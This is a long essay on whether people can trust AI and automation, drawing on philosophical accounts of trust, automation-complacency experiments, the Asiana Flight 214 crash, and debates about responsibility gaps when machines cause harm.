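People would mix the two concepts. A hospital might call its diagnostic software trustworthy because doctors no longer need to question each result, while a patient hearing the word expects something that cares about her or can answer for its mistakes. Ryan and Al both warn that this confusion can hide the responsibility of the companies behind AI.

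The confusion may be less common than they fear. Research by Malle and Ullman suggests that people who are willing to judge whether an AI system is trustworthy are no more likely than others to hold it fully morally responsible. People could also learn the thinner meaning of "trust" instead of giving up the word.

The strongest reason to keep speaking of trust in machines is that we could not otherwise speak of distrusting them. If a machine is the wrong kind of thing to trust, a wary user can say only that she would rather not rely on it. But the woman who can get her benefit only through a bad automated system has to rely on it. She checks what she can and resents the system, and the ordinary word for this is "distrust". When large organisations put people in her position, being able to say that they distrust the system may be worth some confusion about what "trust" means. Saying so may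 also push the designers to fix it.

This is partly a guess about how words will affect people, and it could be wrong. Ryan could also reply that the woman can distrust the agency that chose the system and call the software unreliable or unfair, which would give the agency more information about what to fix. But she can't distrust the right people unless she knows who they are.

The philosopher Nickel proposes a compromise for medical AI. On his account, a doctor trusts a diagnostic system if she gives it discretion over something that matters and expects it to do what it should. If it fails, she blames its designers. People could then speak of trusting a machine while still holding humans responsible for it.

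### Driverless cars, lifts and thermostats

Donati (2024), in *Trust, trustworthiness and the moral dimension in human-AI interactions narrative*, argues that both sides of the debate about trust in AI overlook the moral aspect of dealing with advanced systems. On Donati's account, philosophers who say we can only rely on AI, not trust it, put a driverless car in the same category as a shelf, while others define trust so broadly that it has no moral content. Donati includes Simion and Kelp among the latter because they count an AI system as trustworthy if it is strongly disposed to do what its function requires.

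Donati's main example is a driverless car that can't avoid a collision and has to swerve towards one pedestrian or another, a choice that never arises with a lift. The car's passengers depend on it to get them home, but also to act in line with their society's views on harm and fairness. Donati concludes that artificial agents lie somewhere between people and inanimate objects, and that trust varies with the system.

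A broken lift can kill people too, so the seriousness of a failure can't be the whole difference. Donati considers a similar objection about landmines, and replies that a mine, unlike an autonomous weapon, doesn't assess the situation before it explodes. By that reasoning, an autopilot that is just holding altitude is more like the lift, however many people are on board. The moral side of the driverless car probably doesn't lie in the car either. Engineers either decided how it would choose between pedestrians or left that to its training, and Fossa could say that the passengers are trusting those engineers. Donati shows that something important is at stake when people use such a car, but doesn't show that they have a new kind of relation to it.

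In *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023) propose two notions of trust, one for people and one for AI, that share a common core. In both, the trusted party must be reliable and also have some ethical quality that gives further assurance to the person taking a risk. When a colleague holds a rickety ladder, that assurance is his obligation not to deliberately let the climber fall. With AI, it comes from features such as fairness, transparency and human oversight, so trusting the software doesn't require attributing good will to it.

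They illustrate this with systems that detect skin cancer. Some do as well as doctors in tests, but some have performed much worse on dark skin. The example is weaker than it looks, because a system that often misses cancers on patients with dark skin is unreliable for those patients. Transparency is a better example, because a system could diagnose every patient correctly and still not let them find out why it reached its conclusions.

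A critic might prefer to include these ethical demands in reliance and reserve trust for people. Zanotti and colleagues object that engineers might then treat ethics as a design problem, and that people would end up with less responsibility. But the same could happen with "trustworthy AI" if fairness and transparency became items on a checklist.

They do not want further notions of trust for lifts and thermostats. They think AI is different because it acts with more autonomy, its workings are often opaque, and people use it for decisions with large effects. A conventional autopilot and a simple online calendar seem to be in the same category as lifts. If so, step 5 fails even for people who accept talk of trusting AI, because trust in AI would not be more of what people already give to autopilots.

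### How the accounts compare

Tacca, of the University of Tasmania, thinks that frameworks that allow for trust in AI fit everyday language and users' behaviour better than the standard view does. Critics object that these frameworks miss the ethical core of trust, and Tacca considers the question open.

The table applies the main accounts to a pilot who scans the instruments, a calm passenger who knows the aircraft has an autopilot, and an office worker who follows her calendar without checking it.

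| What trust is | Does the pilot trust the autopilot? | Does the passenger trust the autopilot? | Does the office worker trust the calendar? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation without supervision (step 3) | No | No, she delegated to the airline | Yes |
| Leaving a system unwatched because one judges it reliable (step 3, repaired) | No | Doubtful, since she couldn't watch it anyway | Only if that is why she doesn't check |
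| Efficient reliance (Ferrario) | Yes, to some degree | Yes, perhaps to a high degree | Yes, perhaps to a high degree |
| Reliance on good will or a commitment (Baier, Hawley) | No, but she can trust her colleague | No, but she can trust the crew | No, but she may trust its makers |
| An unquestioning attitude (Nguyen) | No, if her checks are real questions | Yes, if she has put its reliability out of mind | Yes |
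| Reliability with ethical safeguards, for AI only (Zanotti and colleagues) | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not |

Only Ferrario clearly counts the pilot as trusting the autopilot, and he thinks that all reliance involves some trust. The calendar is a better example for anyone who wants to defend step 4. But a calendar error usually leads to nothing worse than a missed meeting, so a user's trust in her calendar is a poor guide to whether she should leave a more important task unchecked.

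## What experiments and accidents show about reliance on automation

Whether a pilot who scans her instruments trusts the autopilot depends on which account of trust is right. But psychologists and engineers can measure whether people who say they trust a system also rely on it, and whether they then stop checking it.

Many experiments on reliance on automation start from a definition that John Lee and Katrina See proposed in *Trust in Automation* (2004). On their definition, trust is a person's attitude that an agent will help her get what she wants when the outcome is uncertain and she is vulnerable. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) counts this among the most commonly cited definitions of trust in AI. The agent can be a machine, so anyone who adopts the definition has already set aside Ryan's objection that machines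 are the wrong kind of thing to trust.

The definition also makes trust an attitude, whereas reliance is something people do. Lee and See held that trust guides reliance but doesn't fully determine it, because workload, time pressure and confidence in one's own skill also affect whether people rely on a system. On their account, as on Castelfranchi and Falcone's, a captain can trust the autopilot and still supervise it.

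Lee and See described three bases for trust: performance, process and purpose. A pilot may trust the autothrottle because it has always held her speed (performance), because she understands how it sets the power in each mode (process), or because she knows engineers built it to do what she is using it for (purpose). She can have one of these without the others. For example, she may have seen it hold her speed many times without knowing how it works.

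### Trust against self-confidence

In the early 1990s Lee and the psychologist Neville Moray studied how operators choose between automatic and manual control. Volunteers ran a simulated plant that pasteurised orange juice. They had to keep the juice hot enough to be safe without spoiling it, and they could set the controls by hand or leave them to the automation. Lee and Moray introduced faults and repeatedly asked the volunteers how much they trusted the automation and how confident they were in their own ability to run the plant.

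*Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1994) reported that volunteers generally used the automation when their trust in it exceeded their self-confidence, and took manual control otherwise. The paper's statistical model accounted for about 61% to 87% of the variation in how people used the three controllers.

If people make this comparison, their choices show only which of the two ratings was higher, not how much they trust the automation. An operator who thinks poorly of a controller will still use it if she thinks even less of her own skill, and one who thinks highly of it will switch it off if she is sure she can do better.

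*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reports a similar modern experiment. The researchers gave 240 adults in the United States an AI assistant for three tasks: spotting grammatical errors, planning a day's travel and answering questions about pictures. They scripted the assistant's answers to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. In each of ten rounds per task, participants either answered for themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time.

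Both of Lee and Moray's factors again predicted delegation. With the other factor held constant, each extra ten points of belief in the AI's accuracy, on a 100-point scale, raised the odds of delegating by about a fifth, and each extra ten points of self-confidence lowered them by about a seventh. Self-confidence was the less dependable factor, since participants' self-confidence ratings before the first round did not reliably predict whether they delegated in that round.

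Participants also learned slowly from the AI's right and wrong answers. They changed their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as far as the rules of probability required given their starting beliefs. They carried their impressions from one task to the next, although the AI's accuracy on the first task had no bearing on its accuracy on the second. A participant who finished the first task rating the AI 30 points higher than another participant did typically began the second about nine points higher.

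Biswas and colleagues treat any such carry-over as irrational. That is a strict standard, since participants believed they were dealing with the same AI throughout, and a person who sees an assistant make grammar mistakes might reasonably doubt its travel plans. The result helps explain the appeal of step 5, which moves from trust in autopilots to trust in more capable AI, because a good experience with one task makes people more hopeful about a different one. That hope may be mistaken, as it would have been for anyone who expected the AI to do as well on the grammar as on the pictures.

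The experiment is a limited guide to ordinary life. Participants saw the correct answer every time, whereas people who book a trip rarely learn afterwards what the best itinerary would have been. Participants also had to either do the task themselves or hand it over completely, so the experiment didn't measure how closely they would have supervised the AI if they could have.

### Steady automation and missed failures

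Lisanne Bainbridge, a British psychologist, described the central problem with having people supervise automated systems in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Engineers automate a job because they think people do it unreliably, then ask a person to watch the machine in case it fails. But people are especially bad at watching for rare events. Bainbridge cited research showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on a source of information where very little happens for more than about half an hour.

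She also noted that if a computer makes decisions faster than a person can, or from more information, the person can't check each one and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. And operators who never practice taking over will lose the skills to do it, although they will probably have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong. The crew of Air France 447 had to do so in 2009, when their autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic. So people are poorly suited to monitoring automation at all times, which is what regulators require of airline crews.

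Automation complacency means checking an automated system too little because it usually works. The best-known evidence for it comes from *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh (1993). Volunteers spent four half-hour sessions at a simple flight simulator, steering and managing the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the engine gauges and dealt with most malfunctions. The volunteers had to catch the ones it missed.

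In one experiment, an automated routine caught a constant share of gauge malfunctions for some volunteers, either about 56% or about 88%. For others, the share switched between those two figures every ten minutes. Volunteers whose routine kept changing detected 82% of the malfunctions it missed, while those whose routine was steady detected only 33%. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. In a second experiment, volunteers only had to watch the gauges, and they detected failures very well whether the routine was steady or not.

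In the second experiment, volunteers seem to have missed failures when other work competed for their attention and the automation had given them no recent reason to check it. This complicates Bainbridge's explanation, because if people missed failures simply because watching gauges is dull, the volunteers who did nothing else should have missed the most. However, the sessions were too short to test what happens after hours of watching, and the automation failed every few minutes, whereas an airline pilot may go years without seeing an autopilot fail.

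Moray later objected to the word "complacency". In *Attention and Complacency* (2000), he and Toshiyuki Inagaki pointed out that someone with several things to watch can't look at all of them at once, so even a person who divided her attention perfectly would miss some failures. To show that an operator is complacent, one must first work out how often she ought to look and then show that she looked less often. Like the operator with the $50-an-hour supervisor, the volunteers at the simulator may have been directing their attention where they thought it would do most good. If so, they misjudged where to look, since they missed two-thirds of the failures, but that is different from thinking too highly of the machine.

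### The crash of Asiana Flight 214

On 6 July 2013, Asiana Airlines Flight 214, a Boeing 777 from Seoul, hit a seawall at San Francisco International Airport in good visibility. Three of the 291 passengers died. According to the pilots' association AOPA, the captain at the controls was an experienced Airbus pilot still learning to fly the 777. The captain monitoring him had long experience of the aircraft but was on his first flight as an instructor, and a third pilot was observing.

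The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents in the United States, reconstructed the approach in *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*. Air traffic control had asked the crew to hold 180 knots until five miles from the runway, and they reached that point much too high. To descend faster, the pilot flying selected an autopilot mode called "flight level change". The aircraft was below the altitude set on the panel, so the system began to climb towards it. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle.

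That last action put the autothrottle into a mode called HOLD, in which it does not control speed. None of the three pilots noticed the change. The pilot flying lowered the nose to get back to the right path and, with the engines idling, the aircraft slowed down.

At 500 feet the aircraft had slowed to 137 knots, the correct landing speed, and was still slowing. It was descending at about 1,200 feet per minute instead of about 700. Asiana's procedures required a stable approach by then, so the crew should have abandoned the landing and climbed away. At about 200 feet they realized they were low and slow, but they did not try to climb away until they were below 100 feet, when the aircraft could no longer do so.

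The pilot flying thought the autothrottle would control the speed. Jacobsen, in *Pilot in Asiana crash was 'very concerned' about routine landing*, reports that he told investigators he believed it was "always working". The summary of the full accident report, the NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014), attributes his error to a "faulty mental model" of how the autopilot and autothrottle interact. In Lee and See's terms, he had no sound basis for trusting the autothrottle's process, whatever its past performance. The autothrottle worked as Boeing had designed it to in that mode.

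Another part of the same system could have prevented the accident. During the approach, the crew switched the flight directors, which display steering cues, off and on, following an informal practice at the airline. The NTSB found that if both switches had been off at the same moment, the autothrottle would have changed modes again and held 137 knots. A pilot probably can't supervise such a system well without knowing rules like this.

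According to the NTSB, the crash probably happened because the crew mismanaged the descent, the pilot unintentionally turned off automatic speed control, and the crew monitored airspeed inadequately and delayed abandoning the landing after they knew they were too low and slow. Contributing factors included fatigue, poor crew communication, the instructor's inadequate supervision of the pilot flying, and complex automation that Boeing's documents and Asiana's training described inadequately. Asiana had argued that its crew reasonably expected the autothrottle to keep the aircraft fast enough, and that Boeing should have designed it to do so, according to WGBH's *NTSB too much technology too little training caused Asiana crash* (2014).

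The airline's policy had also encouraged dependence on automation. It called for full use of the automatic systems and did not encourage pilots to fly by hand on normal flights. The NTSB's *Operational Factors* slides describe the pilot flying as experienced but lacking critical flying skills, which is close to what Bainbridge had predicted thirty years earlier. Hart, the NTSB's acting chairman, made another of her points when he said, in public remarks quoted by WGBH, that designers who try to make up for unreliable people have unwittingly created opportunities for new and sometimes more serious errors.

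The captain flying did not monitor the speed for at least 24 seconds, and the instructor did not for at least 17, according to the NTSB's analysis as quoted by Informa Markets. By step 3, the captain trusted the autothrottle, because he believed he had left an important task to it and was not supervising it. The NTSB also cites research in which operators became complacent about highly reliable systems once they had "a high degree of trust" in them and had manual tasks competing for their attention. It concludes that the crew's lapse "appears to fit this pattern".

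But the NTSB gave four reasons for the poor monitoring: expectancy, increased workload, fatigue and reliance on automation. A tired pilot struggling to get back to the right path might have neglected the speed even if he had no opinion of the autothrottle. The 24-second lapse alone can't show which reason contributed most. Investigators could connect it with a belief about the autothrottle because the captain had told them what he believed, and even then they said only that the two appeared to fit.

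Crashes are also a skewed sample. Investigators study the flights that ended badly because the crew didn't watch their speed, and seldom hear of those where this did no harm. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that Bramble, an NTSB investigator, said expectancy and automation reliance had appeared in other accidents too. That makes Flight 214 less unusual, but it doesn't show how often crews rely on automation in this way without an accident.

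### What people say and what they do

Chatbots and other AI systems have given psychologists many more people to study than cockpits did. Everett and colleagues review this research and separate four things that it often runs together. The first is the system's actual trustworthiness, meaning whether it deserves trust. The second is people's impression of whether it does. The third is the attitude of trust that comes from that impression, a willingness to rely on the system. The fourth is trusting behaviour, such as handing the system a task or changing one's mind on its advice.

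Each of these often leads to the next, but Everett and colleagues find exceptions in both directions. In many studies, people say they trust an AI system but don't use it, perhaps because they are anxious about new technology or think the risk is high. There is less evidence for the opposite pattern, and it is newer. In one study, which had not yet been peer-reviewed, people in several countries said they trusted moral advice from AI less than advice from humans, yet both kinds of advice changed their judgements by similar amounts.

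Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, directly compared what people said with what they did. They asked 410 adults in the United States 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, participants saw what they believed was ChatGPT's choice and could change their own. The advice came from people who had taken the quiz earlier.

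When the advice contradicted them, participants switched answers 58% of the time. Their accuracy barely changed, from 62.7% before the advice to 63.1% after it, because the advice was right about as often as they were. Participants who happened to receive better advice did not accept more of it. Calibration, the match between how much people rely on a system and how reliable it is, was therefore poor, although 40 questions may have been too few for anyone to learn much.

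Participants who reported more trust in ChatGPT's advice also tended to switch more often. The correlation between switching and stated trust was 0.58 for the advice on this task and 0.41 for ChatGPT's advice in general, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Participants gave these ratings at the end of the experiment, so some may have judged their trust by remembering how often they had followed the advice.

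Colombatto and colleagues also asked participants whether ChatGPT had conscious experiences. Those who thought it more likely to be conscious said they trusted its advice more in general, with a correlation of 0.25, but they were no more willing to take the advice, and if anything slightly less. Those who thought ChatGPT was more intelligent did take more of its advice. One explanation for the difference between stated trust and reliance is that some participants meant by "trust" something like what Baier means, which has more to do with a mind than with correct answers to factual questions, such as the population of Colombia. The experiment can't confirm this, because participants decided for themselves what the word meant. Believing that ChatGPT has feelings might also have had a different effect if the questions had been more personal.

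*Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* reports an experiment on how people supervise AI. The 56 participants were engineering students in Milan who were used to AI. They each watched seven short videos and, for every video, answered a question about the order of events. They then inspected an answer presented as an AI's, rated their trust in the system from 0 to 4, and said whether, on a similar task in future, they would refuse the AI's help, use it and check the result, or delegate fully. The table counts their 392 choices.

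| Choice for a similar future task | Low trust (0 to 2) | High trust (3 or 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the AI's help | 88 | 26 |
| Use it and check | 84 | 146 |
| Delegate fully | 3 | 45 |

When these students reported high trust (a rating of 3 or 4), they still chose to keep control in 79% of cases, usually by checking the result. Even at the highest rating, more of them chose to check than to delegate fully. This is a problem for the view that supervision rules out trust, although Taddeo could reply that a student who still wants to check has rated her trust too high.

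Trust did affect delegation. When a student's trust rating was one point above her own average, the odds that she would choose a stronger form of delegation were about 15 times higher. But those odds also rose by about 22% with each successive video, while trust showed no corresponding trend. People can apparently come to delegate more to a system without trusting it more. The students may have been learning the task, getting used to the AI or getting tired.

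### What an unwatched system shows about its user

The bottom row of the table is the best evidence for step 3 in this research. Students chose to delegate without checking 48 times, and in 45 of those cases their trust was high. An observer who inferred high trust from a decision not to check would have been right 94% of the time.

However, the students' situation was the most favourable one for the inference. They could check whenever they liked, lost nothing by doing so, and had just said how much they trusted the system. People at work are often short of time or have no alternative, and then they leave systems unchecked for reasons unrelated to their opinion of them. The students were also only saying what they would do. *Following Delegation Traces* proposes recording what users actually hand over, inspect and take back while they work, but nobody has yet tested the method.

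Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh's experiments show how much having other work to do can affect whether people watch an automated system. Volunteers who also had to steer and manage fuel missed most of the steady routine's failures, while those who only had to watch it caught nearly all of them. If leaving a system unwatched is trust, then the first group trusted the routine more because they had other tasks. The invented example of the operator who started watching again when cameras became cheaper raises the same difficulty for that definition of trust.

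Many people who say they distrust AI take its advice anyway. A defender of step 3 might argue that actions are better evidence than words, so these people trust AI more than they like to admit. This is sometimes true, but Lee and Moray's comparison suggests that people can also rely on a system they think badly of because they think even worse of their own chances without it. Someone who has no idea how to spot an error in a contract may hand it to a chatbot she distrusts, and for the same reason she may not check the result.

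There is also evidence that people become willing to rely on systems they have never assessed. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, participants had expectations of the AI before seeing it answer anything. Their expectations were about eight points higher, out of 100, for each additional point on a five-point scale of their general inclination to trust automation. In one study reviewed in *Decoding Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Aquilino, Di Dio and colleagues, 2025), people given no information about an AI's performance reported more trust in it than people who were given some. In another, people buying health insurance online reported more trust when they could not see that AI was involved.

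Such people may trust in Nguyen's sense, but under the repaired version of step 3 they trust only if a hopeful guess counts as judging a system reliable. So a survey showing that millions of people leave their spam filters alone could support step 4, the claim that people already trust machines, on Nguyen's account without supporting it on the other.

Aquilino and colleagues reviewed 45 studies that measured trust in AI with questionnaires and found that researchers defined and measured it in many different ways. Some questionnaires measure whether people think a system is competent, others whether they think it cares. Everett and colleagues point out that one widely used scale includes both "The system is reliable" and "The system has integrity", so two people can get the same score for different reasons. If a questionnaire counts a belief in reliability as trust, researchers can't use it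 to test whether trust is more than that belief.

Some behavioural measures of trust are no better. Economists study trust between people with a game in which one player sends money to another, who decides how much to return. Researchers have put an AI in the second player's place, but Everett and colleagues remark that an AI is unlikely to value money as a person does. Other researchers measure how far people change their minds after advice, which some would call persuasion.

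Even a consistent measure of trust may not mean the same thing in every country. In one review that Everett and colleagues cite, average trust in AI ranged from 47 out of 100 in Spain to 80 in Malaysia, and they warn that such gaps may partly reflect how people in different countries use rating scales. The kind of system matters as well. In a survey of more than 48,000 people, respondents were more willing to trust AI in healthcare than generative AI. A preprint covering 20 systems found that people's overall trust in Google Maps depended more on how well they thought it worked, while their trust in autonomous killer drones depended more on whether they thought the drones were moral. If that is right, it counts against step 5, because people who trust an AI agent with their money may be judging it on grounds they didn't consider when judging a navigation app.

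To tell whether someone trusts a system in the repaired sense, researchers therefore have to find out why she isn't watching it. They could give her more time or an easy way to check the system, and see whether she checks it. They could also tell her that the system has started to fail and see whether she looks.

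## What delegating a task does to moral responsibility

A captain lets her first officer fly the landing. He comes in too fast, and the aircraft runs off the end of the runway. Investigators will ask him why he didn't slow down or abandon the approach. They will also ask the captain whether she knew he had never landed on such a short runway, whether she briefed him on the tailwind, and whether she was watching the speed and, if so, why she didn't take over.

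A person who delegates a task is responsible for choosing, instructing and supervising the delegate, who is responsible for how he performs it. The two do not divide a fixed amount of blame. If a captain delegates a landing to a well-trained colleague, briefs him properly and twice tells him that he is too fast, she may have done nothing wrong. If she pressed him to land because she wanted to get home, both may be seriously at fault.

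The first officer can also answer questions about what he did. He can explain that he misread the speed, or that he had told the captain he was too tired to fly, which would make her more responsible. He can apologise and do better next time.

Suppose the autopilot flies the approach and comes in too fast. The captain still answers for engaging it, for the speed she selected and for monitoring it, but nobody is in the position of a first officer who flew the approach. Investigators may find the cause of the excess speed in the recorder data, but the autopilot had no reasons to give, and the passengers can't sensibly resent it. Step 6 of the argument, which extends to AI the way responsibility is divided in existing delegation, therefore works for the delegator's part but fails for the delegate's unless someone else can take it over.

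The machine itself is the least promising candidate for moral responsibility. *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* argues that robots can't have the kind of autonomy that moral responsibility requires, because they are products of engineering. In *Trustworthiness and Responsibility as the Key Issues of the AI Application*, Trufanova (2025) holds that only a subject with reason and free will can be responsible. She warns that if people hand decisions to AI systems anyway, they will treat each mistake as a malfunction that is nobody's fault.

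It is fair to hold the captain responsible for the autopilot's performance, as if she had flown the approach by hand, if she selected the wrong speed, but not if she did everything right and the autopilot malfunctioned. Much of the autopilot's performance is the work of the manufacturer's engineers, who decided in advance how it would respond. But they did that work years earlier, and they are responsible for how well they designed and tested the system. If they did that well too, there may be nobody to blame.

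### The argument for a responsibility gap

Philosophers usually say that a person is morally responsible for an outcome only if she had enough control over it and knew enough about it. Kiener (2025) calls these the control condition and the epistemic condition. A pilot whose controls have jammed lacks control, and one whose altimeter has failed without any sign lacks knowledge. But ignorance doesn't excuse someone who should have known better, such as a pilot who runs out of fuel because he never looked at the gauge.

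In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias uses these conditions to argue that learning machines will cause harm for which nobody is responsible. A responsibility gap is a harm for which someone seems to deserve blame, although no person meets the conditions for blame.

Matthias begins with ordinary machines. The operator learns from the manual what the machine will do, which gives her control over it. She is responsible for the results if the machine behaves as described, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. For example, someone who burns down his house with a candle is to blame for the fire, but if the candle exploded, the manufacturer is. Sometimes nobody is responsible and society accepts the loss, as when a technician on Earth is steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with a radio delay of 20 minutes, and it falls into a hole.

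His argument about learning machines runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control it well enough.
2. Some machines go on learning while in use, so their behaviour depends on surroundings that their makers can't foresee.
3. The makers therefore can't predict or control what such a machine will do on a given occasion.
4. Often the operator can't either, because the machine has more information than she does or works too fast for her to check.
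5. The machine can't be responsible.
6. So nobody is responsible for some of what these machines do.

Matthias takes premise 5 for granted. He adds that the responsibility gap will widen, because people won't give up learning machines that do jobs simpler programs can't.

In one of his examples, a group of lifts learns the traffic patterns in an office tower. The lifts leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting at great cost. The manufacturer can say that the lifts had changed their own settings since it installed them. It may even have proved that average waiting times would eventually become as short as possible, but that proof would not have predicted this wait. The lifts learn by trial and error, so the manufacturer has to let them make some mistakes.

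Premise 4 is too strong for most cockpits. Matthias lists radar-based flight control among the systems that people can't supervise, but a pilot can see on the altimeter that the aircraft is descending when it should be level, without repeating the autopilot's calculations.

The more serious problem is that premise 1 is ambiguous. It could require that people be able to predict the particular event, or only events of that kind. The lift manufacturer couldn't have known that this executive would miss this meeting, but it knew that its lifts would sometimes leave people waiting. Matthias replies that a statistic doesn't guarantee against errors, so it doesn't settle who is responsible when one happens. Yet someone who fires a gun into the air in a crowded town doesn't know whom the bullet will hit, and is still responsible if it hits someone. In a footnote, Matthias accepts that a manufacturer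 may be responsible for selling a learning lift without adequate warnings, but he treats this as a separate point, even though for many harms that responsibility may be most of what the victim wants to establish.

He has since put more emphasis on the companies. The Irish Times (2023) reports his view that closing the gap means tackling firms like Google and Apple.

### An autopilot fault that nobody foresaw

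Suppose an airliner is cruising at 35,000 feet when the autopilot suddenly pushes the nose down because data from two sensors arrived in an order the software can't handle. The pilots have been watching the instruments and disconnect the autopilot within three seconds, but a passenger walking back to her seat has already broken her leg. The pilots could not have foreseen the fault from the manual or their training.

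In one version of the case, the manufacturer skipped a routine test that would have revealed the fault. In another, it ran every test a competent engineer would have thought of.

This autopilot follows a fixed program and doesn't learn, so Matthias's argument doesn't apply to it. Under his rule for ordinary machines, the manufacturer is responsible because the autopilot didn't behave as specified. That seems right if the manufacturer skipped the test. But if it tested everything, it knew no more about the fault than the crew did, and it is hard to see why anyone at the company deserves blame. Matthias mostly treats moral responsibility and liability together, which makes it easy to miss that the company might owe the passenger money without deserving blame.

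When an unforeseeable fault in a well-tested autopilot injures someone, the injury is bad luck, not a responsibility gap. Suppose a plane dives suddenly and a passenger breaks her leg. If the first officer had pushed the nose down as a joke, she would rightly resent him. If he had fallen against the controls during a seizure that no doctor could have predicted, nobody would be to blame, and few people would say that a culprit was missing. The autopilot fault is more like the seizure, and people suffered bad luck of this kind long before software existed.

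Sven Nyholm (2017) argues in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* that worries about responsibility gaps depend on picturing machines as acting independently. An automated car can pursue a goal and follow traffic rules under the authority of people who can stop it, but it can't defend what it does or respond to criticism. Nyholm compares the car to a small child raking leaves because a parent has asked him to. The child does most of the work, but the parent started the project and is in charge. Similarly, if an adult takes a child along to rob a bank and has the child hold the gun, the adult is the one to blame.

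For Nyholm, the hard question is which human is responsible. In February 2016 one of Google's self-driving cars hit a bus in California, and Google accepted some responsibility. That May, a Tesla in "autopilot" mode hit a truck, killing the man in the car, and the company said the customer was always in control and responsible. Nyholm suggests asking who was supervising the car, who could have stopped it, whose preferences its driving style followed, who was best placed to observe it and who understood roughly how it worked. He thinks ownership and people's roles matter too. He doesn't try to settle cases in which the owner chooses the destination while the manufacturer monitors the car and updates how it drives.

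In the autopilot case, these questions point to the crew, who supervised the system and stopped it, and to the manufacturer, which understands it and can correct it. But knowing who was in charge doesn't settle who was at fault. The bank robber wanted the robbery to happen, whereas the pilots wanted level flight. If the child with the rake suddenly threw it at a neighbour, the parent should apologise and perhaps pay for the damage, but she might not deserve any blame. Nyholm's answer to Matthias is stronger when he says that unpredictability alone doesn't excuse anyone, because a person who chooses to use a device she knows is dangerous and random is responsible for the harm it does. He accepts that real gaps in responsibility could appear if people lost control of a system and could neither stop nor update it.

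Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that there are several responsibility gaps and that even machines that don't learn can cause them. The table applies their distinctions to the autopilot.

| Gap | What is missing | How it could arise in the autopilot case |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who deserves blame for the harm | Everyone involved has a good excuse |
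| Moral accountability | People who can explain their actions to one another | The captain can't tell the passenger why the aircraft dived |
| Public accountability | An explanation from a public body to citizens | The regulator can't explain why it approved software that a private company had checked |
| Active responsibility | People who are aware of their duty to prevent harm, and able and willing to fulfil it | Engineers think only about performance and leave safety to others |

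Culpability gaps can come from what political theorists call the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that none of them seems blameworthy. Suppose the manufacturer skipped the test because three teams each had good reason to think another team had run it. The fault was easy to find, so someone seems to deserve blame, yet each engineer has an excuse. This is a much better example of a responsibility gap than the fault that full testing missed, but the same gap could arise with a product that isn't automated, such as a ladder.

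Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think such gaps in responsibility matter because people who expect to escape blame have less reason to be careful, and victims are less likely to receive compensation. People may also look for a scapegoat, often the operator closest to the accident, whom Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". Santoni de Sio and Mecacci propose designing machines and the organisations around them to respond to human reasons and abilities, and don't think better technology or new liability laws alone would solve the problem. For the autopilot, that design might mean a display that tells the crew why the nose is dropping and a named engineer who has to confirm that each test took place.

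Kiener goes further and argues that AI leads to an abundance of responsibility, with many people responsible for the same harm. The three teams' managers might be an example, since they should have made it clear who would run the test. Kiener's argument is persuasive for most organisations, where somebody usually had the job of preventing confusion. It is less useful for identifying who is to blame for the fault that occurred despite full testing.

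In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. He disagrees with both the pessimists who want to stop using AI and the optimists who want to bridge the gap, because both assume that it exists. He sees moral responsibility as a flexible practice that can adapt to new kinds of technology. After the dive, the manufacturer would trace the fault, correct it and explain what had happened, and the airline would apologise to the passenger. Tigard's opponents have to say what is still missing, and they could answer that the passenger wants to know whether anyone wronged her, which correcting the software doesn't tell her.

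Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility gaps and technology*, trace much of this disagreement to an older dispute about attitudes such as resentment and gratitude. Some philosophers think these attitudes are fitting only toward someone who is already responsible, so changing how people react can't make anybody responsible. Others think being responsible is largely a matter of how people treat one another, so the practice of holding people responsible could change as machines do.

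John Danaher, a philosopher at the University of Galway, thinks people should welcome some gaps in responsibility. He is concerned with tragic choices, in which every option involves a serious moral loss. A doctor who must give the last intensive-care bed to one of two patients may do everything right and still feel guilty for years. People can pretend that such choices aren't tragic, make someone bear the responsibility for them, or delegate them, and each response has drawbacks. Delegating the choice to another person only passes the burden on, but delegating it to a machine may remove some of it. Danaher thinks this can be worth a gap in responsibility.

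His argument doesn't cover the autopilot's dive, because nobody had to choose between two losses and there was nothing to gain from having no one to blame. It fits Donati's driverless car better, if the car really has to hit one pedestrian or another. Even then, someone decided to let the car choose and someone else designed how it would choose. A hospital could use a machine to spare its doctors from guilt, but it would still have to defend the rule the machine followed.

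In 2016, Luciano Floridi proposed a way to assign responsibility for harms that result from many actions, each morally neutral by itself. Everyone whose action helped cause the harm would be fully responsible for it, regardless of intent or fault, unless they could show that an exception should apply. Floridi wants to prevent shared responsibility from disappearing, and Trufanova quotes his remark that "Too often 'distributed' turns into 'diffused'".

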